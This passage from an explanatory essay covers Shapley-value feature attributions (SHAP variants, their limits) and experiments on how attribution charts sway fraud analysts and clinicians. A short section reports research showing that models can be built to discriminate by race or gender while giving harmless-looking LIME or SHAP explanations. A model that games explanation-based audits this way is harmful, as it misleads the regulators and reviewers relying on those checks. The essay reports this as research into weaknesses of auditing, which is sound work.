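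Researchers disagree about which flaw is worse, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal calculation is the right way to drop a feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas and colleagues took the opposite view for risk management, because scoring impossible cases can give highly correlated features implausibly large values.

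Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that each calculation suits a different purpose. Marginal values are true to the model because they give credit only to features it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they spread credit across related features. When the researchers ranked a loan applicant's features by marginal value and set them to the average one by one, the model's predicted risk of default fell much faster than with the conditional ranking. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking than with the marginal one.

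The loan result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model like this one, a feature's marginal value is defined as how much the score changes when the feature is set to its average, so the result illustrates the definition more than it tests it. The gene result is more informative, but it depends partly on the model, which tended to select a few genes from each correlated group.

Their distinction is still useful for the fraud analyst. She needs to know which inputs the flag depends on so that she doesn't count the same evidence twice, and a conditional value could mislead her into thinking that the app version contributed. An auditor checking for discrimination might prefer conditional values, because they can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a feature its developers left out. Chen and colleagues saw this with a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist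 size. Conditional values credited body mass index, which wasn't an input but is related to the inputs.

### Avoiding a billion calculations

Two features form four groups, counting the empty one, and each additional feature doubles that number. A model with 30 features has more than a billion groups, and the software would have to calculate an expected score for each.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for use with any model, calculates the scores for only a sample of groups. It then looks for values φᵢ that, added to *v*(∅), come as close as possible to those scores. This is a weighted regression in which a group of *s* features has the weight

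(*n* − 1) ÷ [*C*(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)]

where *C*(*n*, *s*) is the number of groups of that size. Groups with very few or nearly all of the features get the most weight. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the regression used every group, these weights would produce the exact Shapley values.

For the payment with a fixed background, the two values must add up to 0.70. The device alone raises the score by 0.20 and the amount alone by 0.10, which leaves a gap of 0.40. Both single-feature groups have the same weight, so the closest fit divides the gap equally, giving 0.40 for the device and 0.30 for the amount, as before.

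Using only a sample of groups gives an estimate, so a different sample can give slightly different bars. Lundberg and Lee also defined SHAP with a conditional background, but KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent, so in practice it uses a marginal one.

TreeSHAP is faster but works only on decision trees and models built from them, such as random forests. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), when a tree tests an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training cases went each way. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains that the algorithm tracks the proportion of all groups that would reach each end point of the tree, so it doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every group. Because of additivity, it can treat each tree separately and combine the results.

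For *T* trees with *L* end points each, a depth of *D* and *M* features, the number of steps in TreeSHAP grows in proportion to *TLD*², compared with *TLM*2^*M* for the direct calculation. With 100 trees, 64 end points, a depth of 6 and 30 features, that is about 230,000 steps instead of about 200 trillion, ignoring constant factors. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the *D*² to *D*. The results are exact for this treatment of absent features, but another version of TreeSHAP uses a marginal background and can produce different bars for the same forest.

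### What the values leave open

A Shapley value, like any description of a model's computation, doesn't show whether the prediction is right. Efficiency guarantees only that the bars add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, whether the score is right or wrong.

The values also don't show that a feature causes the outcome. New devices don't cause fraud, although thieves may use them more often than genuine customers do. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) extends the method to use knowledge of how the features affect each other. The same model and data can then produce different values, depending on whether one feature causes another or something else causes both. The researcher has to get that knowledge from outside the model, and the values still explain only the score.

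Shapley values also don't show what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose the analyst recognises the device as the customer's replacement phone and wants to know what the payment would have scored from a known device. According to the table of scores, it would have scored 0.20 instead of 0.80, a drop of 0.60. The bar for the new device is only 0.40 because it averages the effect of a new device on a large payment like this one (0.60) with its effect on a small one (0.20). An analyst who subtracted the bar from the score would wrongly expect 0.40.

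Even the sign of a Shapley value can mislead an expert about how changing an input would affect the score. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one feature and a score of 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* varies around zero and the average score is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 scores 2, the maximum, and the feature's Shapley value is +2. Any change in *x* would lower this person's score, although the positive value might suggest that a higher *x* would raise it.

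A feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still be relevant. If a new device lowered the score of a small payment by 0.20 and raised that of a large one by 0.20, the device's Shapley value for a large payment would be zero against an ordinary background. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature no credit, or give an irrelevant feature more credit than a relevant one.

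### Objections to duplicated features

Kumar and colleagues also object that the values depend on how many features describe the same fact. Suppose the shop uses a conditional background, and the four scores from the original table are now averages over past payments of each kind. The shop then adds a feature called "device first seen today", which always agrees with "new device" and so adds no information about the payment. The three features can be ordered in six ways. The amount adds 0.10 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.50 in the other four, so its value is about 0.37. The two device features get about 0.17 each. The amount is now the most important feature, and even the combined value for the device has fallen from 0.40 to 0.33.

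*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that exact Shapley values can fail a consistency test for redundant features. It also finds that they are guaranteed to be stable under small changes to the input only if certain conditions hold, such as the model being smooth. A random forest isn't smooth, so its score can jump when an amount goes from $499 to $501, and the Shapley values can jump too.

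One reply is to use causal knowledge again. Kumar and colleagues describe a method by Frye and colleagues that uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the duplicate merely follows from the original feature, its value is zero and the other values stay the same. However, the method does not preserve symmetry, and its results depend on how much the researcher knows about the causes.

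More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are closely correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally accurate models may use different features from the same correlated pair, so a ranking that follows the model can change when the shop retrains it. The paper treats this as a limit on explaining any single model rather than a fault of SHAP, which calculates the values correctly for each model. The analyst may therefore learn little about the payment from the order of two related features on her screen.

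### Worse than guessing, or a different question?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved the best-known negative result. It applies to any method that is both complete and linear. Complete is their term for efficient. A method is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's value depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both conditions, as does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

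If a model could be any of a rich class, such as neural networks, no way of reading its Shapley values is guaranteed to beat random guessing at deciding between two claims about how it behaves near a particular case. For example, the values may not show whether raising the amount slightly would raise or lower the score.

In a model whose only feature is the payment amount, if a $900 payment scores 0.80 and the background average is 0.10, efficiency requires the amount's Shapley value to be 0.70. The value is the same whether the score rises or falls between $900 and $950, because the calculation uses only the scores of the $900 payment and the background payments.

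The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used several attribution methods to predict how the output would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

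Despite these results, Shapley values correctly divide the gap between a score and its background, and for a linear model they show how the score responds to each feature. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the fraud examples here, because it concerns small changes in continuous features and "new device" is a yes-or-no feature. But people do use the values to predict the effect of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

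They propose testing the model directly. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a small change matters, without false alarms, provided the score can't change too abruptly. For the two-feature fraud model, four evaluations fill in the whole table. Telling the analyst that the payment would have scored 0.20 from a known device would answer her question better than the bar does.

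*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes another remedy, giving credit to groups of features. It argues that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for grouped attributions. In the fraud example, a display based on this idea could show 0.20 for the device, 0.10 for the amount and 0.40 for the two together.

### When methods disagree

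Different attribution methods often give different explanations for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that 84% of interviewed practitioners had encountered this problem in their daily work. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

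Some of this disagreement is harmless. The two backgrounds in the fraud example gave opposite rankings, and neither was wrong. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise found that a feature can be relevant with one baseline and irrelevant with another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that how to treat absent features is often the most consequential choice in the Shapley approach, and proposes a checklist for reporting such choices. The checklist seems the most useful response, since an analyst can't interpret a disagreement without knowing whether the methods were measuring the same thing.

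*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree more. This would spare analysts some confusion, but two methods can agree and still mislead them about what would happen if a feature changed.

Disagreement at least gives people a reason to suspect a problem, but attributions can also hide one. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a classifier that discriminates by race or gender but gets harmless-looking attributions from both methods. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. A shop has little reason to deceive its own analysts, but a customer or regulator who receives attributions from a model's seller shouldn't accept them as proof that the model is fair.

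## What feature attributions do to the reviewer

Suppose the shop adds a SHAP chart to the flag on the camera order. An ordinary payment scores 0.10, and the chart divides the other 0.70 of this order's score into four bars: +0.25 for the new address, +0.20 for the foreign IP address, +0.15 for the hour and +0.10 for the price. The analyst may take the flag more or less seriously than she would have without the chart, and either change could be a mistake.

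### How a chart can weaken or strengthen a flag

She has reason to discount the flag if the chart shows that the model used evidence she has already weighed. The largest bar is for the new address, which she thinks is explained by a present for the customer's sister, so it shouldn't renew her suspicion. She could also discount the flag if a large bar belonged to something irrelevant, such as the version of the shop's app. If she knows that the customer orders from abroad every summer but sees no bar for his past orders, she may conclude that the model didn't take this into account. That inference is risky because most charts list only the largest contributions, and his past orders may have lowered the score too little to appear.

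The same chart can make the flag more persuasive. A new address, a foreign connection and an order at 3 a.m. together suggest a thief, and the chart includes no other explanation for them. The reviewer may concentrate so much on the list that she never opens the order history. She may mistake a rough score for a precise measurement because it has two decimal places. Or the chart may only make her more confident in the answer she would have given anyway.

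A researcher can't separate these routes by counting how often analysts agree with the model. Each route predicts something more specific:

| Route | What a study would have to observe |
|---|---|
| The bars repeat evidence she has weighed | At the same score, she moves less when the bars repeat what she knows than when they add something new |
| A bar exposes an irrelevant input | She rejects more of the wrong flags that depend on this input, without rejecting more right flags |
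| The chart lacks a fact she knows | When she knows something relevant that the model doesn't, she departs from the score more often with a chart, and is right to |
| The bars supply a story | Plausible but invented bars raise agreement as much as true ones |
| The list narrows her attention | She looks less at unlisted information and misses more of the decisive evidence there |
| The numbers look precise | "+0.25" raises agreement more than the same reason in words |
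| The chart raises her confidence | She becomes surer of her wrong answers as well as her right ones |

Most experiments with SHAP have measured only accuracy, agreement or confidence, so they can show that a chart changed something but rarely how.

### The first experiments with fraud alerts

The early trials set the pattern for later ones. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, had people judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct, with and without SHAP explanations. The explanations made no significant difference to performance. Participants' recorded reflections suggest that they used the SHAP information, but the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

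Two years later, *How can I choose an explainer?* reported an experiment with three professional fraud analysts and real payments from a retailer's review queue. The analysts first judged 200 payments from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score added. In the last stage they also saw the six largest feature contributions, calculated by SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (a method for tree models). They judged 300 payments with each method.

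| What the analysts saw | Decisions correct | Frauds caught | Genuine payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

On these figures, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and adding the SHAP chart restored most of the lost accuracy while taking almost no extra time. However, the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant, and even the fall from 62% to 51% was significant only by the lenient threshold the researchers had chosen (*p* = 0.08).

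The design allows other explanations too. The stages always came in the same order, so practice or boredom could have contributed. Half the payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the merchant normally sends to review, which may be why the analysts let so many frauds through. The analysts liked TreeInterpreter best, although their accuracy with it was the lowest of the three (56.5%). Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the merchant's real ones and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

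### Eight kinds of Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, ran a much larger comparison in 2026, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew a lot about machine learning, and 25 of the 37 were already familiar with Shapley values.

The cases came from five datasets, which covered real card payments, consumer credit, home equity loans, income and risks in pregnancy. For four of the five, no more than 13% of the reviewers claimed to know the subject.

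Participants always saw the model's score and the data behind it. In most reviews they also saw an explanation, with a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short automatic reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The other reviews had no explanation and served as a control. The explanations all had the same layout, and the researchers varied only the background, which is the set of values that stands in for absent features. Participants then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

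The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For accuracy and confidence the comparison is with no explanation, and for clarity it is with the average explanation.

| Variant | What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
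| Uniform | Any value in the feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | Values from real reference cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Real values, drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a chosen score | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

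No variant significantly improved accuracy, but the estimates are rough. For the joint-marginal variant, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.81 to 1.74. If reviewers got 80% of cases right without an explanation, they could get between 76% and 87% right with this variant. The experiment therefore can't rule out a useful benefit or a modest harm.

The effect on confidence is clearer, at least for the mean baseline, conditional and counterfactual variants. If reviewers without an explanation felt strongly confident in 40% of their decisions, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%. Some of the other increases could be due to chance.

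People found the joint-marginal charts the clearest, but the conditional charts raised their confidence most. One possible reason is that conditional values spread credit over related features, such as the new device and the latest app version in the earlier example. A reviewer who sees two bars pointing the same way may treat them as two pieces of evidence. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with their finding that confidence tended to be lower when charts concentrated the credit on a few features.

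The charts didn't speed reviewers up either. Median review times were 0% to 16% longer with an explanation. This is slight evidence against the idea that reviewers used the chart as a shortcut, although the time they spent reading it could have offset a shorter search through the data.

### Does more confidence mean automation bias?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a serious risk of automation bias, because they raised confidence without raising accuracy. This conclusion goes beyond their data, because neither the main results nor the appendices compare how often people agreed with wrong scores when they saw an explanation and when they didn't.

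Overall accuracy can't show whether a chart changes a reviewer's decisions or only her confidence. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 cases. Without a chart, a reviewer follows 72 of the right scores and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions. With a chart, she follows 76 of the right scores and 16 of the wrong ones, so she makes 76 + 4 = 80. The chart has made her rely on the model more, both when it is right and when it is wrong, but her accuracy hasn't changed. Her accuracy would also stay at 80 if the chart made her surer of her answers without changing any of them, and the audit's results are consistent with both possibilities.

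Feature attributions can even raise people's confidence by giving them support for what they already believe. A SHAP chart often has some bars that raise the score and others that lower it, so an analyst who already suspects fraud can focus on the new address, while one who doesn't can focus on a bar that lowers the score. Wysocki, Lee, Freitas and their colleagues (2022) saw signs of this in an earlier study of healthcare professionals. Most regarded explanations as good for safety and trust, but for a significant number the explanations had negative effects associated with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who uses a chart this way may reject the machine's output with more confidence than before, which is a problem but not automation bias.

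In the audit, the further the model's score was from the truth, the less likely reviewers were to decide correctly, with an odds ratio of 0.19 for each unit on the study's scale. But this estimate combines reviews with and without explanations. The wrong scores may have misled reviewers, or the cases the model scored badly may also have been hard for humans. Reviewers were somewhat less confident when the score was further off (0.80).

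The researchers have published the individual reviews, so someone could settle the matter by comparing how often reviewers agreed with wrong scores in the two conditions. The confidence result is still a reason for caution. At a shop where analysts can escalate a payment to a senior colleague, an overconfident analyst may block the camera order without doing so.

### Clinicians who moved further towards the advice

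*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) measured how far doctors moved toward a computer system's advice. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the advice. The advice was a bare result, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with both the chart and a clinical explanation. The table gives the average weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from their first decision to the advice that the doctors moved.

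| Clinicians | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The faculty, the most senior group, changed the most. They moved about a third of the way toward the machine's answer when they saw the result alone, and nearly three quarters of the way when they also saw both explanations. But the published averages are consistent with a group of only 11 faculty members and nine fellows, so the differences between ranks are uncertain. The increase also varied by department. Emergency doctors went from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.69 with SHAP, while surgeons went only from 0.48 to 0.50.

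This was an improvement only if the advice was right, and these figures don't separate right advice from wrong. The study's outcome was acceptance of the advice. Suppose a senior surgeon would order 2 units of blood and the system recommends 6. At the faculty averages, she would order about 3.4 units after seeing the recommendation alone, 4.3 with SHAP and 4.9 with both explanations.

| What the patient needs | Error with result only | Error with SHAP | Error with both |
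|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 units | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The explanations help a lot if the patient needs 5 units, but they double the surgeon's error if her first answer was right. A hospital could reasonably welcome the higher weights if it knew its system was more accurate than its surgeons, but it would have to establish that separately.

The study also can't show why the clinical explanation added to the effect of the chart. It may have given doctors better reasons, or they may just find sentences easier to accept than bars. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) somewhat supports the second possibility. It tested SHAP and Occlusion-1, a method that removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output, on members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the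 researchers accounted for format, the only clear difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that people mostly preferred text. Again, these are ratings, and people can trust a well-written explanation of a wrong output.

### A car-price experiment with opposing effects

The car-price experiment comes closer to measuring what the audit left out, because it counted answers that people changed from right to wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI system advised them all, and 102 also saw a SHAP chart. The original model was right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that the advice in the experiment was right only half the time.

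Such advice is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, so anyone who knows a little about cars would do better to ignore it. On average, participants changed about 1.0 right answers to wrong ones by following wrong advice (negative consultations) and corrected 0.6 wrong answers by following right advice.

The main analysis uses a questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards, about how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the result. It found opposing links between perceived transparency and negative consultations:

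| Link from perceived transparency to negative consultations | Size |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through giving the AI more responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Overall, people who found the AI more transparent tended to give up more right answers. They also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both tendencies were associated with giving up more right answers. Among people with equal trust in the AI and equal views of its responsibility, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers.

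The idea is plausible, and it fits with how a chart can both expose a weak flag and make it more convincing. But the experiment gives weaker evidence for it than experiments usually do, because the researchers randomised only the chart and couldn't randomise whether a person found the AI transparent. Trusting people may both describe an AI as clear and follow its advice. The questionnaire also came last, so someone who had switched several answers to match the AI might accurately report that the AI was responsible for the result. In that case, the switching would explain the answer about responsibility, not the other way round.

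The randomised part of the experiment shows much less. The correlation between seeing a chart and negative consultations was 0.105, so the chart accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. With 200 participants, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance. For positive consultations, the correlation was only 0.039. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that SHAP charts led people into more errors.

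In Matschak and colleagues' study, people who found the AI more transparent seem to have followed it more often whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they had a lower criterion for accepting advice but were no better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers also argue that transparency increases reliance on wrong advice more readily than on right advice. The separate links do look stronger for wrong advice, but the totals are almost identical, at 0.173 for negative consultations and 0.174 for positive ones.

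### Do charts help some people more than others?

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two experiments to look for differences between people. The 242 participants decided on loan or job applications with an AI's prediction and its stated confidence. Some saw feature attributions for the application, and others saw rules or a broader description of the model.

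When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with attributions as with the other explanations. The AI's stated confidence mattered more, with the odds 2.83 times as high at high confidence as at low confidence. Weerts and colleagues similarly noticed in 2019 that people rely on the score even when they have an explanation.

When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the results depended on participants' need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking). Among those with a low need for cognition, 28% agreed with the wrong prediction when given the general explanations and 11% when given attributions. Among those with a high need, 17% agreed with the general explanations and 24% with attributions. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may use the attributions to reason their way to the AI's wrong answer.

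That would be a good example of reviewers drawing a story from a chart, but the finding is fragile. It comes from 133 decisions, and the paper's regression table implies agreement rates of about 62% to 81% for the job applications, which is hard to reconcile with those percentages. Every group saw an explanation, so we can't tell whether attributions increased or reduced over-reliance compared with a prediction alone. This evidence is too weak to justify a company choosing explanations to suit its analysts' personalities.

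### Misreading the chart, and charts that mislead

Even people who build models misread these displays. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about their use of SHAP and of models designed to be readable. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and the study concluded that data scientists trust such tools too much and misuse them. A fraud analyst will probably find the charts at least as hard to read. She could easily take +0.25 for the new address to mean that new addresses make fraud 25 percentage points more likely, or that the score would fall by 0.25 if the address were familiar, but a Shapley value implies neither.

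Explanations can also mislead people who read them correctly. In *How do I fool you?* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani took a model that used race and gender for bail decisions and wrote explanations that cited related features instead. The explanations matched the model's output closely, and people with relevant expertise were more willing to trust the model after seeing them. The experiment used sets of rules, so it doesn't measure the effect of Shapley values. But Slack and colleagues had shown that a discriminatory model can produce harmless-looking SHAP values, so a SHAP chart could plausibly deceive an expert in the same way.

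This matters even if nobody at the camera shop intends to deceive anyone. If the model depends on a customer's nationality but the chart attributes the flag to his IP address and delivery country, the analyst can't tell from the chart that she should object.

### Can the reviewer do anything with the features?

An explanation can help a doctor reject a wrong recommendation only if she looks at it when something seems wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulations in which an AI gave both safe and unsafe recommendations. They paid more attention to the unsafe recommendations, which suggests that they noticed a problem. But they didn't look much more at any of the four types of explanation on screen when the recommendation was unsafe. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also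 didn't correlate with how much they looked at them, so a hospital would learn little from such ratings about how its doctors used the explanations.

The doctor must also be able to judge the features. Researchers interviewed 13 clinicians from hospitals in Austria, Italy and Germany about a planned tool for detecting cachexia, a dangerous wasting syndrome, in people with lung cancer. Seven considered an explanation essential. The researchers then showed them a SHAP chart for an imaginary patient, with features such as scan measurements of body fat, the pancreas and a hip muscle. Seven said they knew all the features, but when questioned further, several knew little more than the names. Ten said they couldn't use the chart to evaluate the output. The only two who said they could were specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with these scans but don't usually treat the patients.

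The sample is small and the tool unfinished, but the problem is easy to recognise. An accurate attribution to "torso fat" doesn't help an oncologist who doesn't know what value to expect. Fraud analysts may be better off because they can interpret a delivery address or order time, but a model with 111 features will also have some they can't interpret.

Heart specialists were more positive in the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. Some didn't know what a SHAP value was, but after a short explanation most found the chart intuitive. Many said it agreed with their clinical experience. One had expected the blood marker NT-proBNP, which rises when the heart is under strain, to be the most relevant feature, and said the chart "matches what I would have guessed at first glance".

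This kind of agreement helps the doctor check the model, since she would rightly worry if the largest bar belonged to the scanner's brand. She learns less from it about the patient, because she has probably already seen the NT-proBNP result, and a flag that depends on it gives her little new evidence. If the match makes her more certain of the diagnosis, she is counting the blood test twice. An unexpected bar may be more useful, because it either reveals a model error or leads her to something she overlooked.

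The heart specialists also asked for reference lines showing the normal range of each measurement. A bar shows how far a blood test moved the score, and this modest addition would help the doctor judge, independently of the model, whether the result is worrying in this patient. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* likewise focused on whether clinicians could understand and act on an explanation. It asked 10 clinicians about SHAP and two alternatives for deciding whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care.

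## When an explanation helps an expert catch a wrong flag

Feature charts have mostly failed to make reviewers better at telling right flags from wrong ones. One possible reason is that accepting a flag is easy, while finding out that it is wrong takes work. On this view, called the verification account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the flag take less effort than working out the case from scratch.

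### What a check costs and what it finds

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice, though often not a conscious one. Someone who gets an answer from a machine can accept it, check it or do the task herself, and she weighs the effort of each option against the value of being right. They don't write this as a formula, but in a simple version, checking is worthwhile when

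*q* × *r* × *B* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that the flag is wrong, *r* is the chance that the check exposes a wrong flag, *B* is the value of catching one, and *C* is the cost of the check.

Suppose 30% of the flags at the camera shop are wrong and catching one is worth $10. The analyst has three ways to check:

| Check | Wrong flags it exposes | Average gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the customer | 95% | $2.85 | $6.00 |
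| Open his past orders | 60% | $1.80 | $0.50 |
| Study the SHAP chart | 2% | $0.06 | $0.10 |

She should open the past orders and skip the phone call and the chart. She would catch nearly every mistake by phoning, but the call takes too long. The chart is quick to read but exposes almost no mistakes. An explanation can therefore fail because it takes too long to use or because it doesn't expose mistakes.

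Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations failed to help in many earlier studies because checking the machine's answer still took too much work. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the machine explained its answer by listing the ingredients. To check that answer, people had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which was about as much work as judging the meal themselves.

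### Five experiments with mazes

The researchers used mazes to vary how much effort it took to check the AI's answers. Participants recruited online chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. In some conditions the AI also drew its path through the maze, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

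| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze, with or without a drawn path | The path reduced acceptance of wrong answers only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | A drawn path or written directions | People accepted more wrong answers with written directions |
| 3 | How clearly the path showed the mistake | Nobody accepted a wrong answer if the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
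| 4 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | People accepted fewer wrong answers for the larger bonus |
| 5 | The difficulty of the maze and of the explanation | People put a higher money value on explanations in harder mazes, and on ones that were easier to follow |

These results fit the account well. A small maze is so easy to solve that a drawn path saves little work. In a 50-by-50 maze, checking whether a drawn line crosses a wall is much quicker than searching for the exit. Written directions ("left, up, right") describe the same path, but the reader has to trace it herself, and they worked no better than an answer with no explanation in mazes of any size.

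The researchers did not find that people accepted more wrong answers with the written directions than without them. This is also evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting.

The five experiments are not fully independent, because the second and third reused groups of participants from earlier ones. The blue path had only 15 users, who each saw about three wrong answers, so its perfect result is encouraging but imprecise.

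A larger limitation is that the researchers deliberately made every mistake visible, so that poor explanations wouldn't confuse the results. This meant that *r* was close to 1 for anyone who followed the path. A fraud model's mistakes aren't marked this clearly. The experiments show that people will use an easy and reliable check when they have one, but they can't show how often real explanations provide one.

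### Most tasks are less like mazes

Fok and Weld think that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that few explanations do. Mazes are unusual because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall must be right. No similar check can show whether a stranger with a new address is a thief.

Their argument is stronger than the point about effort. A designer can make a slow explanation quicker to read, but the analyst will still need evidence about the buyer, however clear the SHAP chart is.

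Experiments with text support Fok and Weld's pessimism. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised, as with the fake hotel reviews described above. Anything that made people agree with the AI more would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them judge when to disagree.

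Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either influential words highlighted in the review or a written argument for an answer to the logic question.

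People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. But explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The verification account explains why the highlights didn't help people catch mistakes, since a beer review takes only seconds to read anyway. It doesn't by itself explain why they did harm, but a pilot study with 150 participants suggests a reason. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI wrongly calls it positive, highlighting only the praise lets the reader stop after the first sentence. The harm was smaller when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite judgement.

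This also suggests why the written maze directions did no harm. People have to follow "left, up, right" before they have any reason to believe that the exit is correct, whereas a highlighted word such as "delicious" supports the answer at a glance, whether or not the answer is right.

Bansal and colleagues then tried highlighting both sides only when the AI was unsure. There were hints that this moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy compared with other explanations.

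### Two kinds of hard decision

In the mazes, explanations helped most when the task was hard. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse. In that study, 200 people guessed occupations from short biographies, as in the fatigue experiment described earlier. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

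They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without any AI:

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. With five occupations to choose from, *a* can't fall below 0.2, so the difficulty score runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when people are only guessing. If 84% choose "surgeon", the score is 0.2. It doesn't depend on whether the popular answer is right, but the researchers had picked 14 wrong predictions that most people in a preliminary study disagreed with.

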